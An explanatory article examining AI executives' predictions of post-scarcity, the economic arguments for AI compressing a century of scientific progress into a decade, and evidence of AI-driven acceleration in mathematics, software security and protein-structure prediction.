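# Post-Scarcity from Advanced AI: The Promised Gains in Disease, Energy and Government, and the Grounds for Believing Them

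## What is post-scarcity, and who says AI will bring it?

Post-scarcity is a state in which most of the goods people need cost so little that supply no longer limits how most people live. The idea is older than AI. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast that a century of growth would come close to solving "the economic problem". Since 2024 the heads of several leading AI companies have predicted that advanced AI will cure most diseases and make energy plentiful, and one of them adds that it could reduce poverty and improve government. Several expect such gains within about ten years.

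### Post-scarcity, abundance and growth

Economists call a good scarce if people would want more of it than exists if it were free. Nearly everything in a shop is scarce in that sense, and the weak version of post-scarcity would not change that. It requires only that food, shelter, heat, medicine and schooling become so cheap that the lack of them no longer determines how most people live. Tap water in a rich city already comes close. Residents pay for it, but few plan their day around getting it, as people who rely on a distant well must.

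The strong version makes the same claim for all goods, but some goods are limited however capable machines become. The amount of seafront is limited, and only one person at a time can chair a committee. Among AI executives, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, comes closest to the strong version. He wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that given abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else".

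Most of the speakers prefer the word "abundance", which is looser. It can describe a single good, so energy might be abundant while housing is not, and it doesn't specify a price or who can pay it. Fast economic growth is a third idea. Some economists discuss explosive growth, in which the world economy expands by about 30% a year and doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%. Growth on that scale could leave land or nursing care as expensive as before, and most of the gains could go to a few owners. A good can also become abundant without adding to measured growth. When encyclopaedias moved online and became free, their sales disappeared from the growth figures, although readers had more of them than ever.

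The economic vocabulary of scarcity doesn't fit cures well. No cure for Alzheimer's disease exists at any price, so a promise to end the disease is first a claim about discovery and only later a claim about cost. People who promise the end of disease within a decade often answer at once three questions that are better considered separately: whether a problem can be solved, how fast, and whether the solution will reach the people who need it.

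### What "powerful AI" means

The promises assume machines much more capable than the chat assistants of 2024. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given the most careful description of such a machine. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, called it "powerful AI" because he dislikes the commoner term AGI (artificial general intelligence). He listed six properties:

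1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch.
2. It can use every channel open to a person who works remotely, including video, keyboard and internet access, and through them it can order materials or direct experiments.
3. It takes on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and completes them alone, asking for clarification where a good employee would.
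4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each thinking at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, although the physical world may hold them back.
6. The copies can work on separate problems or combine on one, as people in an organisation do.

Amodei summarises the list as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". It is demanding because a system must have all six properties at once. One with the first but not the third could settle a famous conjecture and still be unable to run a research programme for a month. The third, fourth and sixth matter most for medicine, since Amodei imagines a virtual biologist who plans and directs experiments, while many sceptics picture a tool for analysing other people's data.

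In 2024 Amodei thought such a system could arrive as early as 2026, or take much longer. His January 2026 essay about AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeated the definition unchanged. Altman writes of "superintelligence" instead and gives no comparable list, which makes it harder to tell when the conditions for his forecast have been met.

### Who promised what, and by when

Amodei's 2024 essay covers five areas: physical health, mental health, poverty, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Its central forecast is a "compressed 21st century", in which powerful AI delivers 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He reasons that a shortage of ingenious researchers holds back the discoveries that matter most. He therefore predicts that AI will make it possible to prevent and treat nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancer,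 cure most genetic disease and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He concedes that the list rests on no rigorous method and that everything in the essay "could very easily be wrong".

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, went further on disease in April 2025. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. According to Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025), an interviewer for CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him whether AI could end all disease. He said this was "within reach" and added, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." He argued that designing one drug takes on average ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the time to months or weeks, just as AlphaFold had mapped more than 200 million protein structures in a year. This supports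 a claim about designing molecules, which is only one stage in making a medicine. It leaves open how long it takes to prove that the medicine works in patients.

By February 2026 Hassabis's forecast had become later and narrower. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* that he spoke of "radical abundance" and a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years. He expected AI to cure major diseases, whereas the year before he had accepted the word "all". He also expected it to find materials that would ease the energy problem through fusion or solar power. Isomorphic Labs, his Google spin-off for drug discovery, had cancer drugs in preclinical testing, the stage before human trials.

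Altman's June 2025 essay is mainly about two inputs, intelligence and energy, and gives no date for curing any disease. He wrote that both inputs, which have long been the basic limits on human progress, will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. In his account, people build the first million humanoid robots by ordinary means, and those robots then dig minerals, drive trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chip plants and data centres. As data-centre construction becomes automatic, the cost of intelligence should fall towards the cost of the electricity it uses. Altman attaches two conditions, in order: solve the alignment problem, which means reliably getting AI systems to pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without concentrating it in one person, company or country.

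Two newsletter writers with opposite sympathies read Sam Altman's essay as an attempt to persuade. James Pethokoukis, who favours rapid growth, took it seriously in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* but called Altman "hardly a disinterested observer". Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was reassuring people about a future that is bad by default.

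Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, speaks of an "age of abundance" and offers the least detail. At the VivaTech fair in Paris in May 2024, he described a benign future in which AI and robots provide whatever goods and services people want, and everyone receives a "universal high income". The text closest to a plan of action is *Solve Everything*, which the physicist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross and Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, published in February 2026. Its subtitle is *Achieving Abundance by 2035*, its first chapter is "The War on Scarcity", and one of its three founding claims is that cognition becomes a commodity. Daily Friend's *The giddy side of AI* (2026) places both men in an "abundance movement", which is more a shared mood among technologists, founders and investors than an organisation.

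Sina (2026), a Chinese news portal, reported a 23 September 2026 post in which Amodei said that curing most diseases in 5 to 10 years sounded hard to achieve but might still happen. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026) covered his November forecast to investors and similar remarks by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

| Date | Speaker | Promise | Deadline | Conditions | Source |
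|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Elon Musk | AI and robots provide any goods and services people want | None given | A benign outcome, with a "universal high income" | Remarks at VivaTech |
| October 2024 | Dario Amodei | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine | 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives | Powerful AI exists and "everything goes right" | Amodei |
| April 2025 | Demis Hassabis | The end of all disease | "Maybe within the next decade or so" | None attached | Business Today |
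| June 2025 | Sam Altman | "Wildly abundant" intelligence and energy | The 2030s | Alignment first, then wide access; good governance | Altman |
| February 2026 | Demis Hassabis | "Radical abundance", with cures for major diseases and new energy materials | 10 to 15 years | A turbulent transition comes first | Lichtenberg |
| February 2026 | Alexander Wissner-Gross and Peter Diamandis | Abundance | 2035 | Action to build towards it | *Solve Everything* |
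| September 2026 | Dario Amodei | Cures for most diseases | 5 to 10 years | AI contributes at every stage of biomedical research | Sina |
| November 2026 | Greg Brockman | Significant strides in treating disease; eventually, death as a choice | 12 to 18 months for the strides; none for the rest | None reported | TechSpot |
| November 2026 | Dario Amodei | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness become "relics of the past" | "Less than a decade" | None on the forecast itself | TechSpot |

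Amodei and Altman disagree about government. Amodei counts peace and governance among the things AI could improve, while Altman thinks people must supply good governance before abundant intelligence and energy can give them everything else.

All of these speakers run, founded or invest in technology companies that gain when the public believes in AI's potential. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders were splitting about $200 billion in shares.

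### How Amodei's wording changed

In the 2024 essay, Amodei gave four reasons why he had been reluctant to make such promises. He argued that market forces will deliver many of AI's benefits anyway, so he can change more by talking about the risks. He also thought that a company praising its own product sounds like a propagandist, and that too much of this is "bad for your soul". He disliked AI leaders who speak like prophets leading their people to salvation. Finally, he thought a science-fiction tone makes listeners take the claims less seriously. He still wrote the essay because he thought people also need a future worth working for.

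His forecasts in that essay varied by disease. For cancer, he thought deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more, though he expected some rare, difficult cancers to persist. He thought medicine could eventually prevent Alzheimer's, perhaps with simple measures, but warned that existing damage "may be very difficult to reverse". He listed heart disease in a catch-all group under the heading of improved treatment. Most mental illness could "probably" be cured, he wrote, though he noted that he was no expert in psychiatric disease. The 5 to 10 years he allowed for all this would begin only when powerful AI arrived.

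A year later he repeated the forecast on television. According to ifeng (2026), another Chinese portal, he told *60 Minutes* that AI working with the best scientists could speed up medical progress tenfold. He said it might find cures for most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's and even double the human lifespan.

In August 2026 Amodei seemed to turn against this kind of talk. In a long post quoted in Willison (2026), he blamed the public's dislike of AI on a general loss of trust. He wrote that promising AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people thought it deceptive, adding, "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also mentioned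 "early glimmers" of results in biology and vowed to make no empty promises until there were real accomplishments.

A possible early sign became public five weeks later. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported that Claude had discovered a molecular machine that may offer a new way of editing genes, which was the news Amodei was sharing in his September post. The discovery bears on his argument because the 2024 essay named the gene-editing tool CRISPR as an example of the rare discoveries that drive biology forward. It is also a long way from a treatment, and his forecast remained conditional on AI contributing at every stage of biomedical research.

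Amodei dropped the condition in a video that Anthropic released on 10 November for its initial public offering. According to TechSpot, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He did attach "if we do this right" to the next sentence, about an "age of miracles". Doctors objected within a day or so.

EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) pointed out that the 2024 essay was conditional and set a different goal for each disease. The predicted date, however, has hardly changed. In 2024 Amodei estimated that, if powerful AI came early, his list could be complete in 7 to 12 years, or between late 2031 and late 2036. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in late 2036. A listener could take the video as the 2024 forecast without the "if", on the assumption that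 powerful AI has arrived or is about to.

The claim about patients became stronger, because a disease is a relic only when almost nobody has it. Prevention stops new cases of Alzheimer's, but people can live with the disease for many years, so clearing it within a decade would also take a cure for those already ill, which Amodei had thought might be very difficult.

Anthropic's sale documents contain a milder version of the claim. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a letter to investors in which the seven co-founders, including Amodei, wrote that AI would greatly accelerate medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. That sentence gives no deadline and does not mention mental illness.

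## Why might AI compress a century of progress into a decade?

In his 2024 essay, Amodei argues for the compressed century from the history of biology, a field in which he once worked. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) argue from the amount of research that AI could do, and conclude in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. Both arguments depend on more thinking speeding up research, even though part of that work is waiting for experiments, and most of the dispute is about how much it can.

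### Amodei's case from the history of biology

Many biologists doubt that AI can do much for their field, because software that analyses data cannot produce more of it or make it cleaner. Amodei replies that the virtual biologist he envisions would run its own experiments, through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invent new methods of measurement.

Amodei argues that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or altering them precisely, and researchers can adapt each tool to many purposes. Genome sequencing reads DNA, and CRISPR cuts it at a chosen place. Optogenetics lets neuroscientists switch selected nerve cells on and off with light. In CAR-T therapy, doctors take a cancer patient's immune cells, alter them to recognise the cancer and put them back. Amodei thinks such tools matter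 so much because they help researchers work around biology's complicated mechanisms and noisy data, and he thinks most other advances follow from them. He quotes Sydney Brenner, a Nobel-winning biologist, who ranked new techniques ahead of discoveries and ideas as sources of progress.

Amodei's central claim is that these discoveries would arrive at least ten times as often if science had many more talented, creative people. Very few researchers make them, and often the same people make several, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. The discoveries also tend to come late. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used for general gene editing. Scientific opinion can also cause delays, as it did for mRNA vaccines, whose inventor struggled to win support. The successful projects were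 often small and cheap, or began as afterthoughts, so Amodei concludes that ingenuity was scarcer than money.

This evidence is suggestive, but some of it has another explanation. Scientists who have made one famous discovery attract money, equipment and good students, so a second success may owe something to resources as well as skill. Part of the 25-year CRISPR delay was also a wait for data. In 1987 researchers in Japan noticed puzzling repeated sequences in a bacterium's DNA but didn't know what they did. In 2005 several groups compared the stretches between the repeats with databases of known DNA and found that many matched viruses. An experiment in 2007 showed that these stretches protect bacteria from infection, and in 2012 biochemists turned the system into a cutting tool that they could aim at a sequence of their choice. A cleverer scientist in 1990 would have lacked most of the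 viral sequences needed for the comparison, because sequencing, another of Amodei's tools, had not yet supplied them.

That example also bears on his last premise, which is that many of the great discoveries, perhaps most, are independent, so different teams can pursue them at the same time. Amodei accepts that some are not, because a team may need the tool from discovery A before it can attempt discovery B. He guesses that hundreds could be made by someone able to connect what biologists already know. The quantities are at least consistent, since one discovery a year, sped up tenfold for ten years, makes a hundred. He derives his forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years from that tenfold rate. His proof of principle is AlphaFold, which beat decades of careful physical modelling, though he calls it a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

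### The five limiting factors

Economists ask how much more an air force could do with one extra pilot. If it has run out of planes, the answer is nothing. Amodei borrows this idea, which economists call marginal returns, and applies it to thinking. For any task he asks how much being smarter would help, and over what period. Where the returns to intelligence are low, some other input has become the limiting factor, and he lists five:

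1. The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of people can take years or decades.
2. Data may be missing. In biology the shortage is mainly one of quality. Amodei once measured proteins in bulk and found that the results left out which cells the proteins came from, and which part of the cell.
3. Some systems are intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends a forecast only a little.
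4. People impose constraints. An AI that respects the law cannot skip a required clinical trial, and it cannot make people change their habits or governments change their behaviour.
5. Physical laws are absolute. No amount of thinking will send a signal faster than light.

Amodei considers data, the speed of the physical world and complexity the main obstacles in biology, along with human constraints once clinical trials begin. He expects these to limit AI at first, but thinks it will increasingly find ways around most of them, although it cannot change physical laws. For example, AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or build an instrument that collects the missing data.

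Critics have attacked this middle position from both sides. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, answered the passage on marginal returns by stressing human imperfections and current institutional and legal constraints. Amodei had expected a similar objection, and his essay names the economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog, among the careful thinkers who have worried that data or social factors set the pace of progress.

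Some readers on the forum LessWrong thought Amodei's forecast too cautious. In the discussion headed *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, one commenter objected that he seems to imagine a million AIs slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years, without explaining why improvement should stop there. Another argued that human-like robots could make real-world experiments at least ten times faster than if AI worked through people. Amodei addresses the first point in a footnote. He expects powerful AI to help build still more powerful AI, but he thinks this will affect science less than people imagine because other factors will still limit the pace. Robots could speed up handling work, such as pipetting or moving samples, but they wouldn't shorten experiments that depend on waiting for a mouse to age.

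### More projects at once, or each one sooner

Amodei says he chose a tenfold speedup rather than a hundredfold one because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others. A century of progress in one year would require a great many things to go right the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and expensive laboratories. Each experiment has a delay that nobody can remove, and researchers must run some minimum number of experiments in sequence to learn what they cannot deduce.

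He is also open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one year. If the 1,000 years of progress took a full decade, both would be a hundred times the normal rate, but a decade leaves time for several rounds of experiments in each project and one year does not.

AI could speed up research by running more projects at once or by finishing each one sooner. If one team needs ten years to make a discovery, ten teams working in parallel will make ten discoveries in ten years, but the first will still arrive in year ten. A patient who is ill today benefits only if a project finishes sooner. More AI researchers would clearly help run more projects, provided that laboratories, animals and technicians increase too. Whether they shorten any single project depends on how much of the work is thinking.

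Computer designers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. If p is the share of a job's time that can speed up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, then the speed-up S of the whole job is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In a ten-year research project with eight years of reading, planning, analysis and writing and two years of waiting for experiments, p is 0.8. If AI does the eight years of thinking 100 times faster, s is 100 and that work takes about a month. The two years of waiting remain, so the project takes 2.08 years instead of ten, a speed-up of 1 / (0.2 + 0.008), or about 4.8. Even instant thinking would raise the speed-up only to five, because the experiments would still take two years.

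| Share of the time that stays fixed | Speed-up if the rest goes 100 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 5 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 100 |

A tenfold gain therefore requires a fixed share of at most 10%, and 10% is enough only if the rest takes no time. If thinking is 100 times faster, the fixed share can be at most about 9%. A hundredfold gain requires a fixed share under 1%. Few projects in experimental biology come near that, and in many, waiting takes up most of the time.

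Suppose a laboratory must run five two-year experiments in series, because it needs each result to design the next. The chain takes ten years. A million copies of the AI, given enough laboratories, could run a million such chains at once, but each would still take ten years. If the five experiments were independent, the laboratory could start them all on the same day and have the answers in two years. So Amodei's claim that most discoveries are independent is a strong reason to expect more discoveries, but a much weaker reason to expect any one of them sooner.

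Amdahl's law is limited as an objection to Amodei because it assumes that a project's steps stay the same. Amodei expects AI to design better experiments, and to learn so much from a first round that the second can go straight to the key questions. If five rounds become three, the chain takes six years. The formula is right for an AI that only thinks faster about today's experiments, but an AI that needs fewer experiments could do considerably better.

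### The argument from research effort

MacAskill, a philosopher, and Moorhouse work with Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. They base their argument on growth rates rather than the history of biology. The world's human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they use 4%. For AI, they multiply two trends. The computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Companies can therefore run about 25 times as many AI workers of the same ability as the year before. That is a 2,400% increase, so they claim that AI effort grows about 600 times faster than human effort.

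Such growth makes little difference while AI contributes only a small part of research, but it matters once AI reaches parity, meaning that AI systems together can do almost all the thinking that human researchers do. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought parity was likely within two decades and possible well within one. They noted that the best models had gone from near-random guessing to beating PhD-level experts on a test of science questions in 18 months. They also noted that the length of machine-learning tasks that models could usually complete was doubling about every seven months.

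They give two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative one, a shortage of electricity has stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not speed up its own improvement.

| Yearly growth after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Computing power for running models | 2 times | 2.5 times |
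| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort over ten years | About 10 million times | About 100 trillion times |

To find out how much effort a century in a decade would take, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard formula from growth economics:

g = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the current level of technology, and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, represents what economists call "stepping on toes". Researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work, so ten times as many of them make progress only about 5.6 times faster. The exponent β, set at 2.4, represents "fishing out", in which later ideas take more effort because people find the easy ones first. If human research effort grows 4% a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year, which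 they treat as the normal pace.

Sustaining ten times that pace for a decade takes about a 620-fold increase in effort. Effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5 raised to the power 0.75 is 10. It must then grow 40% a year, or about 29-fold over the decade, to make up for the easy ideas already taken. The conservative scenario provides a ten-million-fold increase, enough on this formula for more than 300 years of progress in ten.

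The formula counts only cognitive work, but research also needs physical inputs. MacAskill and Moorhouse account for this by giving cognitive work a weight of 70% and physical inputs 30%, roughly the split between labour and other costs in research spending. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, the first jump in cognitive work must be 3.7 times larger. They then round up generously, from a 620-fold increase to a 10,000-fold one. They also argue that with so much cognitive work available, researchers would plan each experiment with extreme care, reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and build robots to run the rest.

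The result depends on the formula MacAskill and Moorhouse chose. In it, more thinking always produces more progress, without limit, however few laboratories there are. Under Amdahl's law, a project that spends 30% of its time on physical steps can never go more than 3.3 times faster, however much the other steps speed up. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse examine an in-between case, where researchers first use up the tasks they can divide among many workers, so each tenfold increase in effort adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate. A ten-million-fold increase then raises technological growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that under this assumption "the case no longer seems clear".

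The estimate also concerns technology as a whole. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that a century of progress could happen in a decade without any in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields moved fast enough. They name drug development among the areas where slow or expensive experiments would make progress less explosive. A reader could therefore accept their whole argument and still expect cures to arrive only a little sooner.

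### Are ideas getting harder to find?

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known evidence against easy acceleration. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each one produces. In many fields the number of researchers had risen steeply while growth stayed level, so growth per researcher must have fallen. Doubling the density of computer chips, which the industry has done about every two years, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

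In the 2017 working version of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom and colleagues reported that research effort in the United States had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity fell about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also declined at more than 85% of the companies they sampled.

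The economists estimated that the country must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth steady. Over a century, that would make the research force about 200 times as large as today's. To compress that century of progress into a decade, as Amodei wants, AI has to replace this whole expansion as well as speed up the work. A one-off increase in research talent would not be enough. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, ten times as many researchers would raise the pace of progress 5.6 times at first, but the gain would fade as the easier ideas ran out.

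Two criticisms challenge the finding itself. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls it odd to treat exponential growth as the baseline. It argues that chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling was a vastly larger step than the first and unsurprisingly took more people. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, shows that the result depends heavily on the definition of an idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea adds a fixed percentage to the number of transistors on a chip, but rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors.

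Estimates of research productivity in medicine also depend on the assumptions used. Bloom and colleagues counted years of life saved and reported that research productivity fell by factors between 1.2 and 25.3 for heart disease and various cancers. Guzey and colleagues replied that an extra year of life probably takes more ideas as people live longer, because the risk of death climbs steeply with age. On that assumption, medical research became about 1.2 times more productive between 1975 and 2006.

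These objections weaken the claim that good ideas are running out, but they barely affect the test of whether AI could compress a century of progress into a decade. Amodei, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, measures progress against its historical pace, and the data show that keeping up this pace has taken more and more effort. Guzey and colleagues accept that it is reasonable to ask how much effort this pace requires.

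MacAskill and Moorhouse took their value for fishing out, the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find, from Bloom and colleagues. Their 620-fold requirement for research effort therefore already includes this decline, and AI effort may grow by far more than that. They add that some of the apparent waste from adding researchers may come from a drop in average ability, since the most gifted people go into research first. Copies of an AI have no such drop, so the first increase in effort needed could be nearer tenfold than 21.5-fold.

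Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that, if AI automates AI research, each improvement could help produce the next fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds of such a feedback loop at roughly even. They compare a failed loop to the Xerox photocopier of 1959, which saved Xerox's engineers some time and so helped a little with the next photocopier before the effect died out.

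The feedback loop would increase the supply of thinking, though, which is plentiful even in the conservative scenario. The historical data don't show what happens when thinking grows but laboratories don't. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the wages of educated workers, so their "researchers" include the equipment that scientists used. MacAskill and Moorhouse predict a world with millions of times more thinking and perhaps no more laboratories, using numbers from a century in which the two grew more or less together.

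### The premises that carry the conclusion

Some of these premises could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion much. If Amodei's tools drove only half of biology's progress and the other half never sped up, ten times as many discoveries would still make progress 5.5 times faster overall. A decade would then deliver 55 years' worth, which is within his range. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of the supply of cognitive effort has an even larger margin for error. Their conservative scenario provides a thousand times the effort they consider sufficient, so AI could grow much more slowly than they expect and still provide enough.

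Experiments leave much less room for AI to speed up research. Amodei's timetable works if a typical discovery takes a few rounds of testing that each last months. Five two-year rounds would fill the decade before anyone had a treatment to give to patients. The argument is strongest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or software, and where AI can predict a result instead of waiting for it, as AlphaFold does for protein shapes. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of structures that biologists had spent decades measuring, and no comparable collection records how human bodies respond over years to drugs that nobody has made yet.

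Treatments for ageing would take especially long to confirm. Amodei notes that scientists might double the human lifespan within the 5 to 10 years he considers without knowing it, because the people they treated would not yet have lived long enough to show it.

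## Where has AI already sped up discovery, and where has it not?

AI has sped up discovery most in mathematics and in the search for software flaws. In biology and materials science, it has mostly produced predictions and candidates that laboratories still have to test. Much of the difference comes from whether a field has good data for an AI to learn from and a quick way to check answers without physical experiments. Where a field has both, an AI can make thousands of attempts, and a wrong one wastes only computing time. In a field with neither, someone must first collect the data, and each attempt may take months.

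### Mathematics

Mathematicians have written down their proofs for centuries, so AI developers have plenty to train on, and a proof needs no experiment. Software can also check a proof if a person or an AI writes every step in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean. The program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. A human then has to confirm only that the formal statement matches the original problem. For one 199-page proof that OpenAI released in October 2026, that statement is nine lines long.

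The blogger djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often research papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months before December 2026, more than they resolved from 1992 to 2025. No earlier year had more than four, so the annual rate is about 16 times the old record. The best known of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, which Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved in November with internal Claude models.

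Ranking problems by mentions favours famous ones, which AI companies also target, so the count probably overstates the speed-up in everyday mathematics. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade, so the count doesn't support the idea that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples.

OpenAI's October release gives a better idea of how often AI fails. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 and settle special cases of another 27%. That is about 234 complete solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems tried. Each result took about three hours of computing on average, at a cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100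 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, the total was at most about $4 million, and the 94% failure rate hardly mattered. Complete computer-checked proofs accompany 42% of the results. Specialists still need to read the rest, and within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

The gains have so far been limited to mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He thought this was a poor reason to dismiss them, because mathematics influences science and technology slowly, and people who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could eventually apply some of them. Understanding those ideas also takes time, unless people leave that to AI.

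### Software flaws and optimisation

An August 2026 comparison of public records, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, shows an even clearer jump in computer security. Maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, disclosed six vulnerabilities in 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August, at least 18 of which AI had found. A computer can test in seconds whether an attack breaks a program. Important discoveries did not increase as much, however. Across all software, disclosures rose 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number of flaws that attackers were known to be using rose 10%.

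Good data and quick checks make acceleration possible, but they don't guarantee it. Optimisation problems, such as making a chess engine stronger or a scheduling program faster, have long records and quick, automatic scoring, yet none of the seven series in the same comparison showed a clear acceleration. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013 and was still doing so in 2026. People may have spent far more on AI searches for security flaws than on searches for these improvements, or the remaining improvements may be harder for AI to find. AI companies may also be keeping some discoveries secret, especially those that speed up their own AI research.

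### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. It first compares the chain with related proteins from other species. If two positions tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one must fit a change at the other. The program learned to turn these clues into a shape by training on structures that scientists had already measured.

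Those structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists started in 1971 and that holds about 130,000 unique proteins. Measuring a single structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. At that price the training data cost at least $13 billion, although nobody spent the money with AI in mind. The archive also made predictions easy to check. Since 1994, entrants in a regular competition have predicted structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published, so a new program can be tested fairly without anyone running an experiment for it.

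Knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to explain a disease. *AlphaFold two years on* (2024), a review from Google DeepMind, listed things that AlphaFold could not yet predict, including all the shapes that one protein takes as it works, the effect of a single mutation, and how small molecules bind to the protein. Two months later the company announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts many of these bindings.

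Two studies of AlphaFold's effect on laboratory work seem to disagree. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures, and that more of these structures were unlike known ones, but that these researchers published only 2.5% more papers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson's employer, the Innovation Growth Lab, had support from Google DeepMind for the study but kept control of its methods.

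In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein looked at the whole field instead and found that the total number of experimental structures had barely changed. Both findings can be true, because scientists who take up a new tool early may already have had more work under way. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson could match researchers on their past records but not on their plans.

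Hill and Stein also used a natural experiment. Of 570,000 well-documented proteins, only about 8% had a measured structure before AlphaFold. AlphaFold gave the others a predicted structure almost at once but added little for the 8%. Basic research on the proteins with new predictions then rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on the 8%. Some of that rise may be work that shifted away from the 8%, so the total gain could be smaller.

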